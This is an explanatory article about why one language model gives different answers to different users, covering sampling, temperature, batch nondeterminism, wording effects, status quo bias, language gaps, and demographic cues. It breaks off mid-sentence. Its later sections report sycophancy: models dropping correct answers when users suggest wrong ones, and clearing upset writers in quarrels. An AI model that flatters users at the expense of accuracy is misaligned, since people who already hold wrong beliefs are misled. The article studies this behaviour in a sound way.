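# Consistency and influence when one language model serves many users at once

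## How one model answers many people at once

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. When a user types a question into a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, the software runs the model repeatedly, adding one word each time, until the answer is complete. Everything the model learned in training is stored in its weights, usually many billions of numbers that do not change after training. The company trains a model version once and copies the weights onto as many servers as its customers need. Each separate running conversation with the model is an instance.

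Two strangers who ask ChatGPT about a rash on the same evening can get answers computed from the same model weights. Unlike two doctors, who would differ in training and blind spots, two instances of one model version share both, so any difference between their answers must have another cause.

In September 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The company had announced more than a billion active users on 31 July, but that figure covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex, as The Korea Times reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In August, OpenAI claimed a billion weekly users for ChatGPT itself, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.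 All of these figures are OpenAI's own counts.

### From a typed question to an answer

When someone types "Can I take ibuprofen for a bad back?", the software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model processes before it answers. The context opens with the system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer, or a business customer who has built a product on the model, places before the user's messages. A system prompt typically sets the tone, lists things to refuse, gives today's date and describes any tools. The software may then add memory, which is information about this one user that the company stores outside the weights and adds to the context in later sessions. If the product searches the web, the software also adds the pages it found, a step called retrieval. The conversation so far comes next, and the question comes last.

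The model turns this text into numbers, runs them through the weights and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens are often fragments of words. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then samples, which means it picks one token at random, favoring likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The software adds the chosen token to the context and the calculation runs again, so a 200-word answer takes at least 200 rounds.

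In symbols, the system draws an answer y from

p(y | s, m, r, h, x)

where s is the system prompt, m the user's memory, r the retrieved text, h the conversation so far and x the question. The vertical bar means "given". The weights define p, and everything to the right of the bar is context. Since the model produces the answer word by word, the probability of the whole is a product:

p(y | s, m, r, h, x) = p(y₁ | s, m, r, h, x) × p(y₂ | s, m, r, h, x, y₁) × p(y₃ | s, m, r, h, x, y₁, y₂) × …

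The model chooses each word based partly on the words it has already written. An answer that happens to open with "Yes" will usually go on to give reasons for yes, so an early random choice can affect the answer more than a late one.

### The same medical question, asked twice

Two invented users, Anna and Karim, both ask the ibuprofen question in exactly those words. Anna has never used the product. Karim has, and the product's memory of him includes a note that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

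| Symbol | What it stands for | Anna | Karim |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | System prompt | The standard one | The same |
| m | Memory | Empty | "Takes warfarin" |
| r | Retrieved text | None | A page on drug interactions |
| h | Conversation so far | Empty | Empty |
| x | Question | "Can I take ibuprofen for a bad back?" | The same |
| p | Fixed by the weights | One model version | The same version |

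To illustrate the mechanism with made-up numbers, suppose that Anna's answer starts with "Yes" with probability 0.7, "It" with 0.2 and "Generally" with 0.1. For Karim, the probability of "Yes" might fall to 0.05, with most of the rest on words that open a warning. The function p is the same in both cases, and only its inputs differ.

If Karim switches memory off and the software skips the search, his conditions match Anna's, and so do his probabilities. The answers can still differ because the software draws words separately for each answer. With the numbers above, the chance that both answers open with the same word is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so they differ at the first word nearly half the time. That need not matter much, since "Yes, if you have no stomach problems" and "It is usually fine if you have no stomach problems" are the same advice. But when people compare screenshots, they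 can easily confuse variation caused by different conditions with variation caused by different draws under the same conditions.

It also shows where a dangerous answer could come from. With memory off, the context doesn't include the fact that Karim takes warfarin, so he gets the advice meant for an average adult. If he types "I'm on warfarin", he fixes this, because the same fact enters through x instead of m. In either case, the model also needs the general link between warfarin, ibuprofen and bleeding, either from its weights or from a retrieved page. If training had left that link out or got it wrong, every warfarin patient who asked without a search would run the same risk. Such a case is plausible. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* also reports OpenAI's finding that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal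 clinic hours, when there may be no doctor to ask.

### One file, or several

In April 2024, some users complained that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude 3, had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, that tens of thousands of identical servers all load a single model file (the weights), which "never changes". He added that the servers all ran the same software and that nobody had changed the temperature setting.

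This is an employee's word rather than an audit, but it is specific and would have been odd to invent. In the notation, Clinton was vouching for p and for how the software draws from it, but not for s, m, r or h. A user who saw Claude get worse might have been seeing the effect of a changed system prompt, a longer conversation or a run of unlucky draws, while the file stayed the same.

ChatGPT in 2026 is a family of models under one name. According to Asianet Newsable, in August OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for its Free and Go plans, while subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans got GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) describe another model, Terra, that is available in the company's Work and Codex tools but not in ordinary chat. A single spoken exchange can also involve more than one model, because ChatGPT's voice mode can call on GPT-5.6 or the newer GPT-6 Astra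 for searches and difficult reasoning, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026), from the Hungarian edition of its help pages. The software that runs the models also changes. OpenAI wrote in *The work now within reach* that Sol had helped improve its serving software and cut the cost of running it by 20%.

So if Anna is on the free plan and Karim pays for Plus, they do not share a p. In OpenAI's internal tests, Sol gave answers with factual errors about 68% less often than an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and Luna made 62% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. If the tests are comparable, Luna makes about a fifth more errors than Sol (38 for every 32).

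Splitting users by plan makes only a limited difference, because the plans are so unequal in size. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI*, from earlier in 2026, reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so about 6% of users were subscribers. If that ratio held into August, one default model was answering well over nine in ten of ChatGPT's users.

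### What a conversation leaves behind

The model uses its weights to answer a question but doesn't change them. If Karim spots an error and corrects it, his correction becomes part of h and shapes the rest of that conversation, but Anna can still get the uncorrected answer a minute later. This often surprises people who have tried to teach a chatbot something. Their surprise is reasonable, because the chatbot may have thanked them for the correction.

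One instance also has no access to the text of another. A server works on many conversations side by side, but the calculation for each runs on its own context. Memory carries information between sessions only within the same account. ChatGPT's mobile apps now let a user stay signed in to two accounts, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) specify that each keeps its own chats, memory and settings. Text can pass between users' conversations by one indirect path, the web. If Karim publishes a chatbot's answer on a web page, a search on Anna's behalf may later fetch that page, and his y becomes part of her r.

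The other path is training. A company can store conversations, use some of them to train a later version of the model, and then send the new weights to all the servers. OpenAI's US privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets the company train on what users submit unless they opt out, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*. OpenAI (2026) separately excludes people who have opted out of training from its published usage statistics, so the choice evidently exists in practice. Training is slow, and a single chat is a tiny part of the data, but this is the only way that something said in Karim's conversation can affect the weights used to answer everyone.

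### Knowledge with a date, and knowledge looked up

A model's cut-off date is the date its training text ends. People go on writing about an event for years, so the weights hold less information about the last months before the cut-off than about earlier months, and none about events after it.

If a medicines regulator tightens its advice on ibuprofen a month after the cut-off, a model without retrieval gives Anna the old advice in the same assured tone as everything else, because nothing in the weights marks it as out of date. With retrieval, the model or the software around it must first classify the question as needing a search. It then generates a query, a search engine returns pages, and the software pastes passages from them into the context before the model computes an answer. Each stage can fail. There may be no search, the search may return an outdated page, or the model may give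 the passage less weight than the older advice from its training.

Knowledge in the weights helps keep answers consistent across users because it is the same for everyone on a given version and doesn't change until the next one. Knowledge that comes in through r can make answers less consistent. It can change by the hour, and it can differ between two people who ask the same thing in slightly different words, since the wording affects the query. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the next phase of AI* that search use in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year, so more answers now depend on the live web. The weights still shape those answers, because the model's reading of a page depends on them.

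### How much of the use is people asking things

A model can pass on the same claims about the world to many people only if they ask it about the world, so the mix of uses matters. Two common ways of classifying these uses give rather different numbers.

One classification sorts messages by intent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "asking" as seeking information or clarification, "doing" as wanting an output or a finished task, and "expressing" as sharing views or feelings without a request. OpenAI's 2025 figures, restated in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), were 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. The other classification sorts messages by topic. United Nations University's summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that "seeking information" had risen from 14% to 24%, behind "practical guidance"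 at about 29%. Anna's question counts as asking, but by topic it could fall into either category, since practical guidance includes personal advice. For studying influence on beliefs, 24% is therefore too low, and a figure near half is better.

In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, 24% of respondents used AI to look for information in a given week, more than double the share a year before. This is a share of people, unlike the earlier 24%, which is a share of messages. The survey also found that 34% used a standalone AI system weekly for any purpose, so roughly seven in ten weekly users were looking for information.

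*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) is the newest study by outside researchers with access to actual conversations. They paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. A language model sorted the conversations into OpenAI's own categories, and its labels were checked against human ones. Over those three years, the share of conversations in which users sought information fell only modestly, and the share in which they handed over a task did not grow. The share classed as "expressing" rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country.

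This fits poorly with OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which describes AI as moving from something people ask to something they put to work. Its headline figure is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, which is a comparison between settings and doesn't show change over time. The donated histories don't clearly refute OpenAI's description, because the donors were paid online micro-task workers, two thirds of them men, and fewer had office jobs than in the general adult population. OpenAI's data also extend later. But personal use made up 55–64% of the donated conversations in each of the four countries, and OpenAI itself reports that asking is still the largest category outside work.

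As expressing becomes more common, users' contexts differ more, even though the same weights produce all the answers. A user who tells the chatbot about a worry or an illness fills h, and perhaps m, with text that no other user's context contains.

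## Why the same question gets different answers

Even on the same plan, with memory off and a fresh chat, Anna and Karim will rarely get identically worded answers, and occasionally one will get a yes and the other a no. This is partly due to randomness in the software. The rest comes from small differences in how they ask the question, which can matter much more.

### Temperature and the random draw

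If z_i is the model's score for token i, the formula that turns scores into probabilities is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

in which T is the temperature, exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Dividing by a T below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, so the leading token takes more of the probability. A T above 1 narrows the gaps and gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. There is a shortcut for working by hand: take the probabilities at T = 1, raise each to the power 1/T, and rescale them so that they add up to 1.

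Suppose an answer depends on a single token, and at temperature 1 the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1. Two users get the same answer if both draw "Yes" or both draw "No", which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Changing the temperature raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At temperature 0.5, squaring gives 0.81 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.988 and 0.012, so the two users agree about 98% of the time. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the token with the highest score instead.

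How much this helps depends on how strongly the model favored one answer. The table shows the same calculation for a question on which the model is almost evenly split.

| Temperature | Two users agree, if "Yes" has 0.9 at T = 1 | Two users agree, if "Yes" has 0.55 at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 82.0% | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.6% | 52.0% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 79.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

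Halving the temperature barely changes how often each answer to the split question appears. At temperature 0, everyone gets "Yes", and nobody can tell from the answer that "No" was nearly as likely. If "No" is correct, 55% of users get the wrong answer at temperature 1, and all of them do at temperature 0. So a lower temperature raises agreement partly by giving more users the same wrong answer, and a more consistent chatbot isn't necessarily better for its users.

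Long answers rarely match word for word, even when each word is very likely to agree. If two 200-word answers agreed at each word with probability 0.98, they would match from start to finish less than 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). In real text the probability varies from word to word, because grammar nearly forces many words and others have several good substitutes. The calculation still shows why identical text is a poor test of consistency. A more useful test is whether the person would do anything different after reading the other answer.

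### Why answers differ even at temperature zero

Even with the temperature set to zero, the same request often returns different text because of the way computers add numbers.

Computers store most of these numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and rounds back to 1,230. Adding another 4 leaves it at 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post written with Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

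The number format matters too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares a 32-bit format with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use. Bfloat16 keeps only two or three decimal digits, about as many as the three-digit machine.

None of this would matter if the software always added in the same order. He thinks the usual explanation for why it doesn't is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most of these models, has many cores working at once, and the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. But the calculations in a language model's answer generally don't depend on which core finishes first. As evidence, he ran one large matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time.

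The scores a model gives to possible next tokens depend on how many other people are using the server. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch. When the batch is large, there is enough work for each core to do a whole sum by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits one long sum among several cores and then adds up the partial totals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. Karim, asking at a busy hour, and Anna, asking at four in the morning, can therefore get very slightly different scores for the same token, even though no text passes between their conversations.

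Usually the difference has no effect, because the highest-scoring token is well ahead. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their scores can reverse their order, and the software then picks a different token. Each later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the two answers may also differ.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random had at most about an 8% chance of matching. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct.

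He's team then rewrote the core routines so that each sum follows a fixed order whatever the size of the batch, a property engineers call batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 after the team improved one component. He noted that the team had put little effort into optimising the new routines.

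Later work has mostly adopted this explanation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability "a *tractable engineering problem*" and describes a newer method, LLM-42, which generates text at normal speed, checks it, and rolls back where the check fails, so the slowdown falls mainly on requests that need exact repeatability. The disagreement over the cause is also smaller than it looks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* lists batch size among the settings that change a model's responses, along with the number and version of the GPUs, so batch invariance alone would not remove differences between two generations of chip.

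For someone using a chatbot at an ordinary temperature, rounding matters little compared with random sampling. If server load moved the probability of "Yes" from 0.900 to 0.901, two users would still agree about 82% of the time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the effect as this kind of shift in token probabilities, and raises the possibility that it also affects performance above temperature zero. That concern is better supported for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. A rounding difference near the start can change the working that follows, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that this can affect accuracy as well as wording.

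*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference and for keeping the spread of possible answers. The argument has some merit, because a person who asks a chatbot the evenly split question ten times at temperature 1 will probably get a mix of answers that reveals the split, while at temperature 0 all ten answers will be yes. But repeatability doesn't require temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates the two problems. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes the draws repeatable, and batch-invariant software makes the scores repeatable. A researcher with both can keep the variety and still reproduce every answer. Anyone testing whether a chatbot treats two groups of users differently first has to remove this noise or ask enough times to average it out.

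### Measuring the effect of wording

Two people with the same problem seldom type the same sentence. To see how much this matters, a researcher can write k versions of a question that all mean the same thing, put each to the model, and sort the answers by substance. A simple paraphrase-consistency score is the share of pairs of versions that get the same answer:

C = (number of agreeing pairs) / (k(k − 1) / 2)

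Five versions make ten pairs. If four versions get "Yes" and one gets "No", six of the ten pairs agree, so C is 0.6.

C means little without a baseline, which is how often identical wording gets the same answer. In the first example above, two users who typed the same words got the same answer only 82% of the time, so a C of 0.82 across many such questions would mean that wording had no effect. If C were 0.6 and the repeat rate were 0.82, the difference of 0.22 would be due to wording. A high C doesn't prove accuracy either, since a model that answers "Yes" to everything scores 1.

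The score also needs care when a question is reversed. One person with a dishonest colleague might ask "Should I report him?" and another in the same situation might ask "Should I keep quiet about it?" A consistent adviser would answer yes to one and no to the other. A chatbot that tends to answer "no" would tell the first person to keep quiet and the second to speak up.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency in surveys to agree with whatever a question proposes. The researchers gave several models questions that had right answers, in a neutral form with options A and B and in yes/no forms. The models leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing, and showed no general tendency to agree. In English, changing the neutral form to a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to option B by between 31%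 and 203%, depending on the model. This change could make a model more accurate if it had been saying yes too often, and less accurate if it had been saying no too often. The models tested were already a generation old when the paper came out.

The same lean appears in answers to moral questions. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which language models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. The models also tended to answer "no" even when a question was reworded so that the consistent answer was "yes", so the wording of a dilemma could reverse their advice. The human participants did not show this yes–no pattern. Since a separate study found the same lean on questions with right answers, it is less likely to be an accident of either question set.

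A language model's answers on political and moral claims can be consistent across repeated runs but still shift when the prompt includes an argument. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) tested several models on claims such as "punishment should be more important than rehabilitation". The models gave highly consistent answers when shown only the claim. They agreed more when the prompt included arguments for it and disagreed more when it included arguments against it. Repeating the claim alone would not have revealed these shifts. Answers on a few subjects, such as child abuse, hardly moved, presumably because of safety training.

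An explicit instruction has an even stronger effect. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) compared telling a model to support or challenge a claim with telling it what the user believes. Both shifted the model's answers, but the instruction shifted them substantially more. The instruction's effect seems reasonable, since someone who asks for the case against a policy should get it. Slanted questions are a problem when people ask them without meaning to. "Why is ibuprofen bad for backs?" reads like a request for information, but it assumes that ibuprofen is bad for backs.

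### An existing policy or a new one

In a recent study, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested how framing affects chatbots' advice on trade-offs in climate policy. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of their prompts. In the first, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would lose 1% of their emissions savings, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

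The researchers wrote 24 scenarios like this, one for each combination of four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom, and equality), three user roles and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off in steps of one percentage point, up to 100%, and wrote each size once for a new policy and once for an existing one. This gave 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 in total. A separate AI model classified each answer as "proceed", "backtrack" or "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

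On average, the chatbots backed a policy 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% of the time when it was new, as University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) also reports. Since the prompts came in matched pairs, the 36-point gap means the recommendation changed in at least 36% of the pairs. This is more than a harmless difference in wording, because in such a pair the two staffers would get opposite advice.

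Press coverage made the effect sound bigger. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reported that the models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. That figure is an odds ratio, and the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. "About twice as often" is the safer summary, because 70% is about twice 34%. Even the odds ratio calculated from those two averages is only about 4.5 (0.70/0.30 divided by 0.34/0.66). The published figure may be higher because the researchers made comparisons within scenarios, whereas pooling easy and hard cases usually pulls an odds ratio towards 1.

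The tendency to answer "no" could also make a chatbot look conservative in this test, because "no" to a new policy and "no" to a repeal both leave things as they are. An older experiment suggests that this tendency isn't the full explanation. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) asked 24 simulated people to divide a budget between highways and car safety. They chose from four possible splits rather than answering yes or no, and the experiment changed only which split the question described as the current one. Every model tested still showed considerable status quo bias, although OpenAI's GPT-4o showed less than the others.

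People have the same bias. In an Irish experiment, reported in *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a nationally representative sample read a description of a town layout that favoured walking and cycling. The half who were told the layout was planned rated it lower than the half who were told it was already in place. This effect was larger than that of being a cyclist or a regular driver.

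Some of this caution is sensible, because repealing a policy has its own drawbacks, and a policy's existence is weak evidence that somebody weighed it up and found it tolerable. So the right answers to "should we adopt this?" and "should we repeal this?" needn't be exact opposites. Wynes suggests that favouring the status quo might be good in areas such as proven medical advice. But it's hard to see how the drawbacks of switching could justify an average gap of 36 points across trade-offs of every size from 1% to 100%, particularly for something as easily reversed as pausing a wind turbine.

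Random variation scatters users' answers in both directions and cancels out over a large population, whereas framing pushes everyone who frames the question the same way towards the same answer. If officials in two countries ask about the same rule, and only one country has it, the chatbot will tend to advise both to keep their country's current policy. According to Anthropocene Magazine, this lean appeared whether the existing policy helped or harmed the climate. Only 6.2% of the variation in the answers came from which of the six chatbots was replying, so asking a second chatbot would be a weak safeguard. Asking the question both ways round is a better one. Wynes similarly recommends asking the chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

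The same researchers found no strong sign of this bias in requests for recipes or advice on home heating. Of the suggested recipes, 40% were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the heating recommendations were heat pumps. These requests are a weaker test because they set an existing option against a new one less directly than the policy prompts did.

Nobody has established where the bias comes from. An obvious guess is that the models learned it from human writing. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gives this some support, though it studied a different bias, loss aversion, which is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The researchers gave models reports of human experiments and then offered them lotteries. The models accepted 51% more lotteries after one report than after another that described people choosing differently. Whether the human sample had more than 10,000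 people or fewer than 50 made almost no difference. The effect shrank but didn't vanish when copying people meant losing money on average.

In the same paper, ChatGPT weighed losses only about 9% more heavily than gains when it had no report to read, which counts against the simplest version of the guess. Most of the effect there came from the context and little from the weights. A web search can therefore introduce a bias that the model would not otherwise have shown. If the software retrieves an article about how people usually choose, the chatbot may lean the same way, even if the study behind the article is weak.

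### The same question in another language

A model uses the same weights to answer a question in English or in Swahili, but the tokens are different, and the training text contains far more English. The model may have learned a fact from thousands of English pages and still fail to produce it when asked in Swahili.

University College London measured this effect for climate science in a study of 33 models commissioned by UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, average accuracy was 88.6% in English and about the same in Spanish, French and Portuguese. It was 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili.

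The ten-point gap means that Swahili speakers got wrong answers nearly twice as often as English speakers, 21.7% of the time compared with 11.4%. If the questions were the same in every language, then on average at least one in ten got a right answer in English and a wrong one in Swahili. Repeating the question or lowering the temperature would not remove a gap like this. Swahili speakers who also read English could reduce it by asking in English, but those who don't read English are the most exposed to it.

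The effect of wording also depends on the language. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that the phrasing of a question changed the answers significantly in English, German and Polish, but that only the English answers leaned clearly towards "no". A developer who corrects this bias in English may therefore not have corrected anything in German or Polish. Testing a chatbot's consistency only in English also means testing it in the language where it probably performs best.

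### Which differences newer models have reduced

Engineers know how to eliminate the variation that comes from server load, but doing so slows the model down. Newer models, however, do more reasoning before they answer, which gives a rounding difference more steps in which it can change the answer. For most users, neither the fix nor the longer reasoning matters as much as the random sampling of words.

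Newer models should be more consistent on factual questions because they are wrong less often. If a model is right 90% of the time under each of two wordings, it must be right under both at least 80% of the time, and on those questions the two answers agree in substance. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.6 Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. Applied to an illustrative error rate of 10%, that reduction would bring the rate down to 3.8% and raise the minimum agreement from 80% to over 92%. The same reasoning applies to any two versions of a question, including translations, but only if accuracy has risen in both.

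Framing effects have been more persistent so far. ScholarPeer reports that two models from 2026 showed the same pattern as the other chatbots in the Waterloo study, although GPT-4o's smaller bias in the budget experiment might have suggested that the problem would fade as models improved. The lean towards "no" is harder to judge, because the models in the 2025 test are now well out of date.

There is reason to expect greater accuracy to make a model more consistent on factual questions but not on questions of value. As a model becomes more accurate, it more often gives the same correct answer to a factual question however the question is worded. But there is no agreed answer to whether a wind farm should give up 1% of its emissions savings to protect migrating birds, so training can't make a model more accurate on that question. A developer could still train a model to treat the two framings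 alike, but would first have to decide how much weight an existing policy deserves.

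## How answers change with who is asking

People often reveal something about themselves when they ask a chatbot a question. They may mention a job, a country or an opinion, write in a dialect, or make mistakes typical of someone writing in a second language. These details become part of the model's input, so they can change the answer even when the question stays the same.

### Changing one detail about the user

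In the standard test, researchers ask the same question, change one cue about the user and compare the answers. Because the model draws words at random, they repeat this over many questions and compare averages.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran the test with 14.8 million prompts about health care, salaries and legal rights. In one prompt, a user who has had unexplained weight loss for two days asks whether to see a doctor, yes or no. The right answers don't depend on the user's race or gender. The researchers signalled race in four ways: a first name, an earlier conversation with someone of that race, a plain statement such as "User is a Black male", or a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1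 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, at least two of the cues for race showed clear gaps between Black and White users in opposite directions. A researcher who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the race gap 32% of the time, and of the gender gap 23% of the time. These figures are a good reason to distrust any audit that only swaps names, though they aren't quite error rates, because the majority could be wrong.

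The cues produce different results partly because each one also changes other things about the prompt. An earlier conversation makes the context longer and introduces new topics, and dialect changes the wording of the question. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it recognised Black users 99% of the time from a plain statement but only 10% from dialect. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect shifted its answers more than those of the other two models. It was apparently responding to the wording without classifying the user, so a developer couldn't prevent the worse answers by deleting racial labels from the context.

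In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues to a user's identity across seven models, using 10.5 million responses. The cues gave similar results overall but led to different conclusions about which groups the models treated differently. Explicit statements of identity produced stronger bias than subtler cues. Few people state their race when they ask about a salary, so tests that rely on such statements probably overstate the bias most users experience.

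### When a difference is justified

Suppose a nurse and a parent both ask how much ibuprofen a four-year-old weighing 16 kilograms can have. The nurse might get the dose in milligrams per kilogram and a list of conditions that rule the drug out. The parent might get the dose in millilitres of syrup, with advice on how long to wait before the next one and when to call a doctor. This difference is justified because each answer suits what the person knows and needs to do.

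The amount of drug should still be the same. If the two answers convert to different maximum doses for the same child, at least one is wrong. The model also can't check that the first user is a nurse, and a worried parent could type the same words. Hospitals give higher doses of some drugs because staff monitor the patient, and an answer that gives the higher dose should mention the monitoring.

Suppose supporters of two rival parties each ask whether unemployment rose under the last government. Official figures show whether it did, regardless of which party the user supports. If one supporter gets a yes and the other a no, the difference is unjustified. Differences can also be unjustified when every sentence in both answers is true. For example, one answer could dwell on the rise and the other on the recovery in the final year, leaving the two people with opposite beliefs.

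A useful check is to imagine showing each person the other's answer. The nurse and the parent would see at once why their answers differ, while the two party supporters would have good reason to feel misled. Developers make a similar comparison when they test a model for neutrality. Tailoring an answer to the warfarin note in Karim's memory also passes the check, since the note changes which answer is safe for him.

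### Agreement with the user's stated view

An opinion is the easiest cue to add to a question. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) edited 333 tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism into plain statements and gave them to five chatbots. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.63 to 6.22. Those chatbots are now outdated. The most familiar was GPT-3.5, and the smallest had 400 million weights. The measure was also crude, because agreeing that climate change is a serious threat isn't necessarily flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a newer test, SycoDrift, which labels the validity of each of the user's claims to separate appropriate agreement from sycophancy, or agreement at the expense of accuracy.

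The newest measurements use questions with one right answer. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open-weight models about 42,600 factual questions, first without a suggestion from the user and then with a right or wrong one. They worded the suggestions in 21 ways. The table gives averages over the models and nine topics.

| The user suggests | If the model was right without a suggestion | If the model was wrong without a suggestion |
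|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 19.5% of answers become wrong | 9.6% become right |
| The right answer | 4.5% become wrong | 52.8% become right |

Without a suggestion, the models were right about 57% of the time. Combining that with the table gives a rough estimate that they would be right about 77% of the time when the user suggests the right answer and about 50% of the time when the user suggests a wrong one. People who start with a wrong belief are therefore the least likely to get a right answer. By these figures, including a guess improves the odds of a right answer only if the guess is right more than about a quarter of the time.

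The wording of the suggestion also mattered, and accuracy with wrong suggestions fell to 28% when the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" Seo and colleagues caution that this wording may turn the task into continuing a story rather than answering a question. A user's claim to be an expert changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. Larger models resisted wrong suggestions better, although most of the improvement came below about 10 billion weights.

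The 19.5% counts only questions that the model had got right on its own, so it can't be read as progress from the 63.7% average rate at which models agreed with users' wrong beliefs in a 2025 study, cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), which measured something different. Seo and colleagues also tested no commercial models and required answers of a word or phrase with no reasoning, which is unlike ordinary use.

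*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including the commercial models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of its two datasets comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers compared each model's independent verdict on a post with its reply to the writer. In all seven models, the verdict changed from blaming the writer to clearing them significantly more often than the reverse. A gentler tone towards someone who is upset is justified, but a different verdict on the same facts is much harder to defend, especially since the other party to the quarrel could be asking the same model.

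### Why training produces agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human approval. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then trains it on example questions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training then has raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Raters can't check every fact, and people tend to like being agreed with, so raters will sometimes prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one.

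Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect. In a common idealised version of this training,

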